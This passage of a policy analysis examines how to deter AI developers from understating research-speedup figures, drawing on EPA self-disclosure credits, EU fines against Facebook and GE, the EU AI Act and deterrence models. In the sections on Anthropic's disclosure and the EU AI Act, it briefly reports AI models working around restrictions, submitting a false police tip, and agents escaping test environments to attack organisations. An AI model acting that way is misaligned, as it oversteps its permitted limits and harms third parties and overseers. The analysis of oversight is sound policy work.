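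The available evidence favours the advocates. In *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, 18 of the 22 company insiders interviewed had first tried to fix the problem internally. That sample is small, and people may describe their own conduct generously. The SEC doesn't require internal reporting, but it can increase an award for it. If an employee goes to the SEC within 120 days of reporting internally, the SEC treats the date of the internal report as the date of the tip. In fiscal 2025 the SEC did not reduce any award for interference with a company's internal reporting system.

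The 120-day rule would suit a quarterly speedup report. Larkmoor's engineer could tell the company that the filing was wrong, give it time to correct the figure, and keep her claim to a reward if it did nothing.

Larkmoor could still protect itself by letting fewer people see both its internal estimate and the number it files. If only the chief executive and one lawyer knew what the company had filed, the measurement team would not know of any discrepancy to report. A law could prevent this at little expense by requiring the company to show the final filing to everyone who worked on the estimate.

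## Credit for correcting one's own errors: the EPA Audit Policy

When an employee tells a company that a filing is wrong, the company can correct the figure or hope that nobody else notices. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes several American firms that discovered in the early 1990s that practices they had thought harmless broke emissions rules. They told regulators, who might never have found out, and received large fines. The best-known case involved Coors, the Colorado brewer. Industry demanded protection, and by August 2001, 26 states had laws that kept companies' internal environmental audits out of court, gave companies immunity for violations they reported, or did both.

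The EPA objected that these laws hid evidence from investigators and from people the pollution had harmed. Its alternative was the Audit Policy, a discount on fines that took effect in January 1996.

### What the EPA waives and what it keeps

An EPA civil penalty normally has two parts. One recovers the economic benefit, meaning whatever the company gained by breaking the law. The other, the gravity component, is the punishment on top. Under EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), the revised version still in force, a company pays no gravity component if it meets all nine of these conditions:

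- It found the violation through a regular audit or compliance system.
- It was not doing monitoring that the law already required when it found the violation.
- It told the EPA in writing within 21 days after any officer, employee or agent had good reason to think that a violation might have occurred.
- It did so before an inspection, an information request, a complaint from outsiders or a whistleblower's report.
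- It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any harm.
- It agreed to take steps to prevent a repeat.
- It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that site in the past three years.
- The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent danger and broke no court order or settlement.
- It cooperated with the EPA.

A company that meets every condition except the one about regular audits gets 75% off the gravity component. Whether a company gets full or partial credit, the EPA may still collect the economic benefit, so that a company can't undercut its law-abiding competitors by complying late. If a factory saved $50,000 by delaying a repair and the gravity component is $150,000, it pays $50,000 with full credit, $87,500 with partial credit and $200,000 with none. The EPA also generally won't recommend prosecuting a company that comes forward, unless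 its managers knew about the violation or hid it. Individual employees can still face charges.

The EPA's condition about required monitoring would cause problems if applied to AI. If a law made Larkmoor recalculate its AI research speedup every quarter, an error found through that calculation would earn no credit. An error found in an extra, voluntary check would qualify, even if the law then required Larkmoor to report it.

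### Why a cheaper confession can work

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) modeled self-reporting in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, just before the EPA adopted its policy. In their model, a company compares the certain fine for reporting itself with the expected penalty for hiding, which is the fine for an unreported violation multiplied by the chance of being caught.

Suppose 100 companies could each break a rule. The fine is $100,000, and the regulator inspects one company in ten at random, so hiding a violation costs $10,000 on average. Forty companies would gain more than that, so they break the rule. The regulator then offers a $9,900 fine to any company that reports itself, and all forty accept because it is less than $10,000. A company that would gain only $9,000 still obeys the rule, so deterrence is almost unchanged. The regulator now needs to inspect only a tenth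 of the sixty companies that reported nothing. That is six inspections instead of ten, which saves $20,000 at $5,000 each.

The six companies the regulator inspects are all innocent, but it has to keep inspecting because the forty that came forward did so only to avoid the risk of being caught.

The discount for self-reporting has to be larger when violators are less likely to be caught. A regulator that catches one violator in ten has to take about 90% off the fine, while one that catches half of them has to take off only about 50%. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small to persuade anyone to report.

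If the fine for a violation is $100,000 and the regulator inspects only one company in a thousand, a company that hides a violation pays $100 on average. It will report itself only if the fine for doing so is below $100, which is too small to deter anyone. A 75% discount would leave a fine of $25,000, so no sensible company would report itself.

Larkmoor would have an even stronger incentive to stay silent. In one quarter, a software fault led it to file 1.9, just below the audit trigger, instead of 2.5. Suppose Larkmoor later finds the fault, the chance of anyone else finding it is 2%, the fine is $1 million, and the audit would cost the company $3 million in staff time and delay. The expected cost of staying silent is 2% of $4 million, or $80,000. Correcting the figure costs $3 million even if the state waives the whole fine. One solution is to audit every developer each year whatever it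 files, so that a correction brings no extra audit.

### What companies have actually disclosed

Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations to the EPA between 1995 and 2020, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *A Look at EPA's Audit Policy and Voluntary Self-Disclosure*. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations disclosed under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with about 20,000 that the EPA had handled in the ordinary way. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17% of the others. The average fine, before any discount, was $5,674 per disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases.

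In 511 of the 600 violations that the EPA highlighted in a 1998 newsletter, the telephone company GTE had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

The way the EPA calculates fines may explain the pattern. A company that reports itself still owes the economic benefit, so Pfaff and Sanchirico calculate that reporting is worthwhile only if the chance of detection exceeds the economic benefit's share of the total fine. GTE's economic benefit was $52,264 and its gravity component was $2.38 million, so reporting was worthwhile if GTE thought its chance of being caught was above about 2%. A company that had saved a great deal by not installing pollution controls might owe half its fine as economic benefit, and would need to expect detection at least half the time. Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this explanation against others, such as that companies report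 small violations to distract attention from large ones.

A false speedup figure is a reporting violation, like GTE's missing paperwork, but the incentives are closer to those behind an undisclosed emission. GTE gained almost nothing from its violations, whereas Larkmoor avoids an audit by understating its speedup.

Researchers disagree about whether enforcement leads companies to disclose their own violations. *Corporate Self Policing and the Environment* compared all 551 companies that used the policy over two years with 551 violators that the authorities had caught. It reported that large companies used the policy more, mostly to disclose violations of reporting requirements, and found no evidence that inspections increased use of the policy. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that individual facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently been inspected or faced an enforcement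 action. Their result fits the theory better, and the first study may have missed the effect because every company in its comparison group had already faced enforcement.

Short and Toffel also found that facilities that disclosed a violation and promised to police themselves improved their compliance on average, and that regulators began to inspect them less. But facilities were less likely to keep the promise if they had poor records or had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities under heavy surveillance were more likely to keep it.

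The EPA now takes most disclosures through an online portal that processes routine cases automatically. Its inspector general found that the agency lacked adequate controls to ensure that its screening identified criminal conduct and imminent hazards, National Law Review reported. The threat of enforcement behind the policy may also be weakening. *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) describes the agency's retreat from protecting clean air and water. If companies expect fewer inspections, they have less reason to disclose violations, however large the penalty reduction.

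### Prosecutors and accountants

The Justice Department offers companies a bigger reward by declining to prosecute them. Under its Criminal Division's policy, revised in May 2025, a company normally qualifies if it reports misconduct before the government learns of it, cooperates fully, fixes the problem and has no aggravating circumstances. It must still give up its profits from the misconduct. The department extended a similar approach to most of its other corporate criminal cases in March 2026. A company that narrowly misses the conditions can get up to 75% off its fine, and one that cooperates without having come forward can get up to 50% off.

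The department is also more forgiving than the EPA about whistleblowers. A company can still qualify if an employee who complained internally has already gone to the department, as long as the company reports within 120 days of the internal complaint. That gives the company time to check whether the employee is right.

Accounting rules require companies to correct their errors but don't reduce penalties for doing so. A listed company that decides investors should no longer rely on its past accounts must announce this within four business days. It must also take back any bonuses that executives received because of the wrong figures, even if nobody was at fault. Companies can correct smaller errors in their next report without an announcement, so managers have a reason to call an error small.

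### Corrections in the AI laws and proposals

California lets a developer amend an incident report when it learns more, but none of the three state laws makes a developer correct a summary of internal-use risk that it later finds to be wrong. Nor does any of them promise a lower fine if it does. A court could consider a prompt correction when weighing the severity of a violation, but the company can't count on that. Because the good-faith exception doesn't excuse a non-compliant document, Larkmoor might give the Attorney General evidence of a violation that nobody else had noticed if it corrected the 1.9 it had honestly reported.

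The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would require the Under Secretary of Commerce to set up a way for developers to amend incident reports "as necessary". Developers would need this because they would have only 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to believe it had occurred, and early accounts are often wrong. The bill provides no similar way to amend the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. Its penalty sections for reports give no credit for correcting errors, although a company could stop the daily fines for a continuing violation by correcting it.

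For very large developers, the bill relies on the outside verifier. If the verifier concluded that something in a developer's earlier post-assessment report was no longer accurate, or was materially misleading, it would have seven days to tell the government. The developer would then have seven more days to give the verifier a plan for any corrective actions. The bill would give the developer no credit for finding the mistake first.

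The proposal from the advocacy group ARI goes furthest, because it protects good-faith corrections and truthful disclosures. But it sets no deadline for corrections and does not specify whether a correction still counts after an examination has begun. A truthful filing could also lead to stricter reporting duties or count as evidence that the developer had broken its own safety framework. ARI would not call those consequences penalties, but Larkmoor's executives might well see them that way when deciding whether to disclose a problem.

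### What disclosure cost Anthropic

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported on October 9, 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

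In one case in July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but Fortune reported that the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The false tip hurt nobody, so California's law probably did not require Anthropic to report it. The company was publicly criticized for disclosing it and got no legal credit. It also disclosed the incidents while the Federal Trade Commission was seeking documents about safety incidents at AI companies. Another developer could reasonably conclude that it is better to say nothing about a tip in a spam folder. But Anthropic had other reasons to disclose. It listed its shares the following month, and a company about to sell shares to the public takes a serious legal risk if it hides known problems.

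The police complained about the delay, though, and a correction rule can help shorten such delays. A company that has promised to report within three weeks of discovery also has a reason to build monitoring that would find such a tip sooner, or it would have to explain why it took two months.

### A correction rule for speedup filings

A rule for speedup figures could borrow the EPA's deadlines and add a few terms:

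1. The developer tells the regulator within 21 days after any employee has good reason to think that a filed figure is wrong, and files a corrected figure within 60 days.
2. An officer signs an explanation that gives the cause, the date on which anyone first had reason to doubt the figure, and the other quarters it affects.
3. The developer gets no credit if the regulator has already opened an inquiry into the figure, asked for the records or heard from an employee.
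4. The regulator waives the fine, but any audit that the correct figure would have triggered goes ahead at the developer's expense.
5. The waiver does not cover a figure that anyone responsible for the filing knew to be wrong on the day it went in.

Suppose Larkmoor's chief executive reads the memo giving the figure as 2.5, reports 1.5 in April and plans to correct it in October, after the company has finished training its next model without an on-site auditor. The explanation filed with the correction has to include the date of the memo. If the chief executive gives the true date, Larkmoor gets no credit. Giving a date in September instead would be a second false statement, which investigators can check against email. The late correction would also draw attention to the April records. The scheme is therefore worse for Larkmoor than hiding the figure permanently, which only detection can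 deter.

Larkmoor would do no better by correcting the figure sooner. It could file 1.5 on April 30 and correct it on May 20, inside the deadline, hoping that the regulator had already chosen its audits for the quarter. But it would lose the benefit under the fourth term and the waiver under the fifth.

Ending the discount once an inquiry begins weakens a company's incentive to confess after that point. Once California's regulators had begun asking Volkswagen about its cars, the company's supervisors could expect heavy fines whether or not they confessed, and they kept lying for more than a year. Kaplow and Shavell's analysis suggests shrinking the discount as the evidence mounts instead. A regulator could keep the full waiver for companies that come forward unprompted and cut the penalty by perhaps a quarter for those that tell the truth promptly after the first question.

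Deliberate ignorance is harder to prevent. Larkmoor's managers could tell the measurement team not to check the project start dates until the autumn. Nobody would then have good reason to doubt the April figure, the 21-day disclosure period would not start, and the October correction would look like an honest discovery. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, propose basing fines on how hard a company has looked for its own violations. Even if the regulator found an error first, a developer that had run the spot checks on schedule would pay a smaller fine than one that had put them off.

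The regulator could also record whether each correction raised or lowered the figure. Honest mistakes should make a figure too high about as often as too low, and a company facing an audit trigger has a strong reason to correct the ones that are too high. If Larkmoor had corrected four figures in three years and all four had gone up, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 16. That wouldn't prove misconduct, but it would be a good reason to open an inquiry.

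## Fixed caps and turnover-based fines: Facebook's WhatsApp filing and the EU AI Act

Waiving a fine is a useful reward only if the fine is large, and the state AI laws cap the fine for a first false statement at $1 million. The European Union usually sets its caps as a percentage of a company's annual revenue, which European law calls turnover. In May 2017 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Facebook €110 million under such a cap for giving it misleading information about the WhatsApp merger.

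### What Facebook told the Commission

In August 2014 Facebook asked the European Commission to approve its purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp, for which it had agreed to pay about $19 billion. The Commission needed to know whether Facebook could combine the two services' data. Facebook wrote in the notification form that it would be unable to match its users' accounts with WhatsApp accounts reliably and automatically. It repeated this on September 23, in reply to written questions the Commission had sent five days earlier. The Commission cleared the merger in October 2014. Its decision, quoted in Bird & Bird's *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts*, found that Facebook would be "unable to automatically and reliably associate" an account with a WhatsApp phone number.

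In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The European Commission investigated and found that automatic matching had already been technically possible in 2014, that Facebook staff had known this, and that Facebook had known matching was relevant to the merger review (*Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017).

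The law capped the fine at 1% of Facebook's turnover for information that was intentionally or negligently wrong. The Commission called the breach "at least negligent", so it did not have to prove that Facebook had lied deliberately. Daily Research News put Facebook's turnover at $27.6 billion, which makes the cap about $276 million. The fine was worth roughly $122 million at the time, or 0.44% of turnover. The Commission considered the two breaches serious because they had kept relevant information from it. It reduced the fine because Facebook had admitted the breaches and waived its rights to see the case file and have a hearing, which sped up the investigation.

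The false statement had not changed the result. In 2014 the Commission had also analysed the merger on the assumption that matching was possible, and had found no competition problem. Facebook still had to pay, because the duty to give correct information applies whether or not the information affects the decision. Under the state AI laws, by contrast, Larkmoor could argue that a false speedup figure was not material. But Facebook kept WhatsApp. Agence Europe's *Facebook fined EUR110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp* reported that the European Consumer Organisation regretted that the Commission had not reconsidered its approval. Losing a $19 billion company would have cost Facebook far more than any fine the Commission could impose for the filing.

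The percentage ceiling replaced a fixed cap in 2004. Until then, a company could be fined at most €50,000 for one piece of wrong information in a merger case. The drugmaker Sanofi paid that amount in 1999, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission fines Facebook 110 million for providing misleading information* (2017). Facebook, the first company fined under the new rules, paid 2,200 times as much.

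### General Electric's secret turbine

General Electric (GE) notified the Commission in January 2017 that it was buying LM Wind Power, a maker of wind turbine blades. LM also supplied GE's competitors, and the Commission wanted to know whether GE would gain by cutting them off. That depended on how strong GE would be in offshore turbines a few years later. GE wrote that it was not developing any offshore turbine more powerful than its 6-megawatt model, but it was developing a 12-megawatt one and already marketing it to customers. Nine days after the filing, one of those customers wrote to the Commission, unprompted, describing GE's plans. GE withdrew the notification and filed again with the correct information, and the Commission approved the purchase in March.

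In *Case M.8436* (2019), the European Commission found GE negligent because GE knew the form well from earlier mergers, it had described its competitors' future turbines at length while leaving out its own, and its lawyer had signed a declaration that the information was correct to the best of his or her knowledge and belief. The Commission added that development projects are so secret that a regulator can often learn about them only from the company itself. The same is true of unreleased AI models.

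Bloomberg's *GE Fined $58 Million as EU Cracks Down on Bad Merger Info* reported that the Commission fined GE €52 million. GE's turnover was about €103 billion, so the fine was about 5% of the €1.03 billion maximum. GE's turnover was roughly four times Facebook's and it got no credit for cooperating, yet its fine was less than half as large. Facebook had committed two breaches and GE one, which probably explains only part of the difference.

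### Fines under the EU AI Act

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine if the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules for such models, refused the Commission access to a model, ignored a required measure, or supplied "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". When setting the amount, it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The provider can respond to the preliminary findings before any fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

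Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* lists a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading national authorities, which enforce much of the rest of the act. Breaking most of the rules those authorities enforce can bring a fine of up to 3% of turnover, so the maximum is lower for misleading them than for the violation a company might be hiding. Article 101 avoids this by setting the same 3% limit for both.

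The act doesn't require developers to report their AI research speedup. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand information from their providers, and the providers of the most advanced models must address the risk of losing control of them. If the office asked Larkmoor for its best estimate of the speedup, and Larkmoor answered 1.5 after its chief executive had read a memo estimating 2.5, that answer could be a violation. Article 101 has no good-faith exception, though a developer that took proper care would not be negligent.

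The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2, 2026, a year after their duties began. In July the EU had postponed the act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement against general-purpose models began on time. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24.

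In October the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of test environments in the summer and attacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or January. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and had not yet fined anyone under Article 101.

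Those cases may test how far the act applies to a developer's internal work, because the act exempts research activities. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but legal experts have doubted this. A false answer to the Commission's questions would be a separate breach. The company would then have to argue that the Commission had no power to ask, which is harder to do after answering.

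The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission demand unusually deep access to a model, equal to or greater than that of the provider's own employees, and reopen a case that it closed based on misleading information. Staffing may limit the Commission more than its legal powers do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

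### The ceilings on one company

If Larkmoor had annual revenue of $50 billion, it would take in about $137 million a day, $5.7 million an hour and $95,000 a minute. The table also includes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026.

| Design | Highest fine | Share of revenue | Time Larkmoor takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
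| $1 million cap | $1 million | 0.002% | 10.5 minutes |
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | 0.73% | 64 hours |
| 1% of turnover | $500 million | 1% | 88 hours |
| 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 3% | 263 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act, most violations: $2 million a day for a year | $730 million | 1.46% | 128 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying a shutdown order: $20 million a day for a year | $7.3 billion | 14.6% | 1,279 hours |

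The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut down a dangerous model. Companies would also have to report certain incidents (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Events that could lead to an order include a model concealing its capabilities (Politico, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). The bill's daily penalty caps are higher than the $1 million a day that the FRONTIER Act would set for most violations.

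### Percentages against fixed sums

A fixed cap on fines becomes a smaller share of a company's revenue as the company grows. When Larkmoor had revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine was 0.2% of its revenue. At $50 billion, the same fine is 0.002%. A legislature can raise the cap, but that takes time and votes. Europe kept its €50,000 limit for well over a decade.

The usual reply is that regulators seldom impose fines close to a percentage ceiling. Facebook's fine was 0.44% of its turnover and GE's was 0.05%. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million for breaking the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms (Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova, 2026). That was well under 1% of its parent company's revenue, although the law allows fines of up to 10%.

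But the ceiling does affect the size of ordinary fines. Larkmoor would pay about $25 million at GE's rate and about $220 million at Facebook's. Even the lower figure is 25 times the most California could fine it for the same false summary. The ninefold gap between the two rates is a better objection to percentage-based fines, because a company can't work out in advance what a false answer will cost.

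Revenue is also a poor measure of a developer's importance. A laboratory could spend $3 billion of its investors' money on training models while selling only $20 million of services. One percent of its turnover would be $200,000, less than California's fixed cap. The AI Act addresses this with its €15 million alternative, which sets the maximum fine for any company with turnover below €500 million. The state laws instead exempt such a laboratory from their main penalties.

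The opposite problem arises at Google, which earns most of its money from advertising. If Google and a company that sells only AI filed the same false figure about equally advanced research, Google's maximum fine would be many times higher because of its advertising business, which had nothing to do with the report. Defenders of turnover-based fines would answer that a fine must be large enough for the company to notice. Legislators who find that answer unsatisfactory could instead set the fine as a percentage of a company's AI spending, which the FRONTIER Act already uses to decide which developers count as very large. For the laboratory with $20 million of sales, 1% of its training costs would be $30 million.

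With a fixed cap, a developer's lawyers can tell its board exactly how large the fine for a mistake could be, and a wrong project date in a spreadsheet never exposes the company to a $1.5 billion fine. The Commission has to keep its turnover-based fines proportionate, but a cautious company plans for the worst case and may send every answer through several rounds of legal review. However, an executive who intends to lie can also budget for a fixed fine. A law could keep the fixed cap for careless errors and use 3% of turnover for statements the company knows are false.

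### When a false figure continues

A daily fine can grow much larger than a fixed cap, but only if the violation lasts. Defying a shutdown order continues for as long as the model runs, but it is less clear whether a false statement is a continuing violation. In the GE case the Commission treated the submission of incorrect information as "an instantaneous infringement", which a company commits when it sends the information. If an American court took the same view of a false speedup figure, a fine of up to $1 million a day would total at most $1 million.

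The same question affects how long a regulator has to act. The Commission had three years from the day of a merger filing to pursue wrong information in it, unless it began to investigate within that time. If WhatsApp had announced its change in the autumn of 2017 instead of August 2016, Facebook's statements of August and September 2014 might have been too old to pursue. The AI Act's limit is five years, and for "continuing or repeated conduct" the five years start when the conduct stops. A developer that repeated a false answer every quarter could therefore be pursued until five years after it stopped.

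A law can avoid the uncertainty by treating each day a false figure stays uncorrected as a new violation. Unlike a single fine, this gives the company a reason to correct the figure quickly. But it can punish honest companies more than liars. Suppose the penalty is up to $1 million a day from the date of filing. Larkmoor files 1.9 on April 30 because of its software fault, finds the fault on September 1 and corrects the figure on September 22. Its maximum fine is $145 million. If the chief executive had knowingly filed 1.5 on the same day and an employee had exposed it a week later, the maximum would be $7 million.

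A better rule starts the count when someone at the company first has good reason to doubt the figure. If companies had 21 days from then to report the problem and 60 to correct it, as in the EPA's policy on self-reported violations, the honest company would owe nothing. A chief executive who had read the memo before filing would get no grace period. If investigators found the memo on October 31, the maximum penalty would be $184 million.

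Periodic penalties under Europe's Digital Markets Act can run from a simpler date, the deadline for complying. The Commission gave Google 60 days to end its violations, after which it can charge periodic penalties of up to 5% of Google's average daily turnover. For Larkmoor, 5% would be about $6.8 million a day. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalties among the amounts the Commission may have to set, but gives no rate for them. An AI regulator with this power could order Larkmoor to file a corrected figure or hand over its estimates. The daily charge would begin when the deadline passed, so nobody would need to argue about when the error started. However, the regulator would have to suspect the figure before it could issue the order, and the charge would not cover the months before the order.

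## Whether penalties deter understatement: Danish tax audits and a worked example

A higher maximum fine matters only if it changes what companies file. No AI developer has yet paid a fine for a false report under the state laws or the EU's AI Act, so nobody can observe the effect directly. Evidence from income tax is the best substitute, because a tax agency can audit people at random and measure how much income they left out.

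### What the Danish audits found

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 individual Danish taxpayers. The tax agency thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the other half. The next year it sent audit warnings to randomly chosen people in both halves. Some letters said the audit was certain, while others said the agency would audit half of the group.

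People had left out about 0.3% of the income that an employer or a bank also reported to the tax agency, and roughly 40% of the income that only the taxpayer reported, such as earnings from self-employment. The overall rate was about 2%, because third parties report some 95% of Danish income. These are minimum figures, since auditors can't find cash income that left no trace.

People whom the agency had audited declared more self-reported income the following year, and so did those who received a letter threatening an audit. Neither changed how much people declared of the income that employers and banks had already reported.

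Kleven and colleagues also tested whether people evade more tax when they gain more by it. Danish tax rates jumped at certain incomes, so people with nearly the same income could save different amounts by hiding an extra krone. Higher rates led to more evasion, but the effect was small. The experiment provides good evidence that detection deters evasion, but it did not vary the fines, so it provides no evidence about whether larger fines would.

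An AI research speedup figure resembles self-employed income, because no one else reports it. The 40% isn't a forecast for AI developers, which are companies with lawyers and many employees who can see the records. But developers would probably also understate less where someone else reports the same information, and a legislature could require such reports for some of what they file. If a cloud company had to tell the regulator how many chip-hours it sold to Larkmoor, and a chip maker how many chips it shipped, Larkmoor could hardly hide a whole cluster. These suppliers wouldn't know which jobs agents had started, though, and their reports would show less about Google, which designs many of its own chips and runs its own data centres.

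### When a lie pays

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treated breaking the law as a decision in which the offender weighs the gain against the punishment and the chance of receiving it. In the simplest version for a false report, lying pays when

B > p × q × F

Here B is the gain from the lie, p is the chance that somebody detects it, q is the chance that the state then proves liability, and F is the fine. Becker used a single probability of conviction, but splitting it in two is useful because auditors and informants mainly raise p, while clear definitions mainly raise q.

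These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for an AI developer. Suppose a speedup of 2 or more obliges Larkmoor to keep its newest model out of its own research until it has built new safeguards, and the delay would cost $200 million. The chief executive has read the memo estimating a speedup of 2.5 but reports 1.5. The chance of detecting the lie is 0.1 and the chance of then proving liability is 0.3, so three such lies in a hundred end in a fine.

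| Fine | Expected cost if p = 0.1 and q = 0.3 | Expected cost if p = 0.5 and q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, California's maximum for one false summary | $30,000 | $400,000 |
| $365 million, a year of daily $1 million fines | About $11 million | $146 million |
| $1.5 billion, 3% of Larkmoor's revenue | $45 million | $600 million |

At the lower odds, lying is profitable whichever fine applies. The break-even fine is $200 million divided by 0.03, or about $6.7 billion, which is 13% of Larkmoor's revenue and more than four times the maximum it could face under the AI Act. At the higher odds, two lies in five end in a fine, and the break-even fine falls to $500 million, or 1% of revenue. Starting from the lower odds, raising only the chance of detection to 0.5 would reduce the break-even fine to $1.3 billion, while raising only the chance of proof to 0.8 would reduce it to $2.5 billion.

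The size of the gain matters just as much. If a figure of 2 led only to an audit costing Larkmoor $3 million, the break-even fine would be $100 million at the lower odds and $7.5 million at the higher ones. If legislators attach serious consequences to the speedup figure, it becomes more useful, but understatement becomes harder to deter.

A detection rate of 0.1 is low compared with one estimate for corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. Andersen's former clients came under extra scrutiny, which made frauds already under way more likely to surface. The comparison suggests that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud each year. With a detection rate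 of one third, and q still at 0.3, Larkmoor's break-even fine would be $2 billion. But auditors, analysts and short sellers read a listed company's accounts, so misstatements there may be easier to detect than those in a confidential summary of internal-use risk, which may have no careful reader.

The chance of proof is low because the figure is an estimate. The state would have to show that Larkmoor's number misrepresented its evidence, show that the difference was material, and defeat the company's claim that it acted reasonably and in good faith. If the state had a two-in-three chance on each point, and the three were independent, it would win about 30% of the time. Two in three is a high estimate for the first point if competent staff have reached estimates of 2.5, 1.6 and 1.2. If the law instead required a list of every estimate that reached an executive, the state would only have to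 prove that one was missing. A 93% chance on each point would give a q of 0.8.

### The same fine for a bigger lie

If the fine doesn't depend on the size of the lie, a company that has decided to lie has no reason to keep the lie small. Suppose that, a few years from now, Larkmoor's best estimate is 4 and the law imposes stricter safeguards at each whole number. Filing 3.5 would save it $100 million, and filing 1.5 would save it $600 million. If the expected fine is $45 million either way, the small lie would net Larkmoor $55 million and the large one $555 million.

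A larger lie is also easier to spot, which offsets some of this, but only if somebody is checking. An outside evaluator could hardly tell 3.5 from 4 but might well notice that 1.5 was wrong.

Large lies probably matter most. According to *Fraud Power Laws*, a study of company accounts, the largest 20% of detected misstatements that inflated income make up 92% of the total amount misstated. This suggests that a penalty scheme that works only against small lies misses most of the harm, though it doesn't show that flat fines cause large ones.

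A legislature could set the fine as a multiple of the gain. To deter understatement, the multiple has to be at least one divided by the chance of being fined, which is 33 at Larkmoor's lower odds. Canada's competition law allows fines of three times the benefit a company gained from a deceptive claim, which is enough only if at least one in three such claims ends in a fine. A court would also have to calculate the gain, and Larkmoor would argue that the delay it avoided would have cost it very little.

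### Checking the reports that suit the filer

Regulators can raise p cheaply by choosing carefully which reports to check. Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) analyses a deal in which one party has an uncertain income that the other can learn only if someone pays for a check. The parties agree in advance when to check and how much the party with the income will pay the other. The best fixed rule is to check only when the reported income falls below some cut-off. Above it, that party pays a set amount without a check.

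Bonds work in much this way. A company pays its bondholders the agreed interest whether its year was good or superb, and they pay accountants to examine its books only if the company says it can't pay. The company therefore gains nothing by reporting a good year as superb or a superb year as good.

Larkmoor gains from a low speedup figure, so the regulator should check low figures. A rule that audits every developer reporting 2 or more instead sends auditors to companies that have already admitted to a high figure, and none to the company that filed 1.5 to avoid them. Auditing a fast-moving developer may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it does little to test the reported figure. A developer that reports 2 could simply adopt the safeguards.

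Suppose eight developers file each quarter, six of them report less than 2, and the regulator can make two checks a quarter. A developer that falsely reported a low figure would face no check under the audit-the-high rule. Its chance of a check would be 25% if the regulator drew two names at random from all eight, and 33% if it drew them from the six low reports. If computing bills and hiring made three of the six look odd, including the false one, and the regulator drew from those three, the chance would be 67%. At 33% a quarter, a developer that repeated the false report for four quarters would have an 80% chance of at least one check.

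Townsend also showed that random checks can leave both parties better off than a rule that always checks low reports, which would help a regulator with eight developers and a small budget. But his model assumes that a check always reveals the truth. Real checks, like METR's at Anthropic, leave a wide range of possible speedups. A check of Larkmoor would therefore have to focus more on evidence of what the company knew, such as the memo, than on the true speedup.

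### Costs beyond the fine

The condition so far includes only the fine, and companies caught lying often lose far more in other ways. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for financial misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and only 231 companies paid a fine or civil settlement. Yet the 585 companies lost an average of 38% of their market value when news of the misrepresentation came out.

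Karpoff and colleagues attributed 24.5% of that loss to investors correcting a price that false accounts had inflated, and 8.8% to expected legal penalties. They attributed the remaining two thirds, more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, to lost reputation, meaning that customers, lenders and suppliers would offer the company worse terms from then on.

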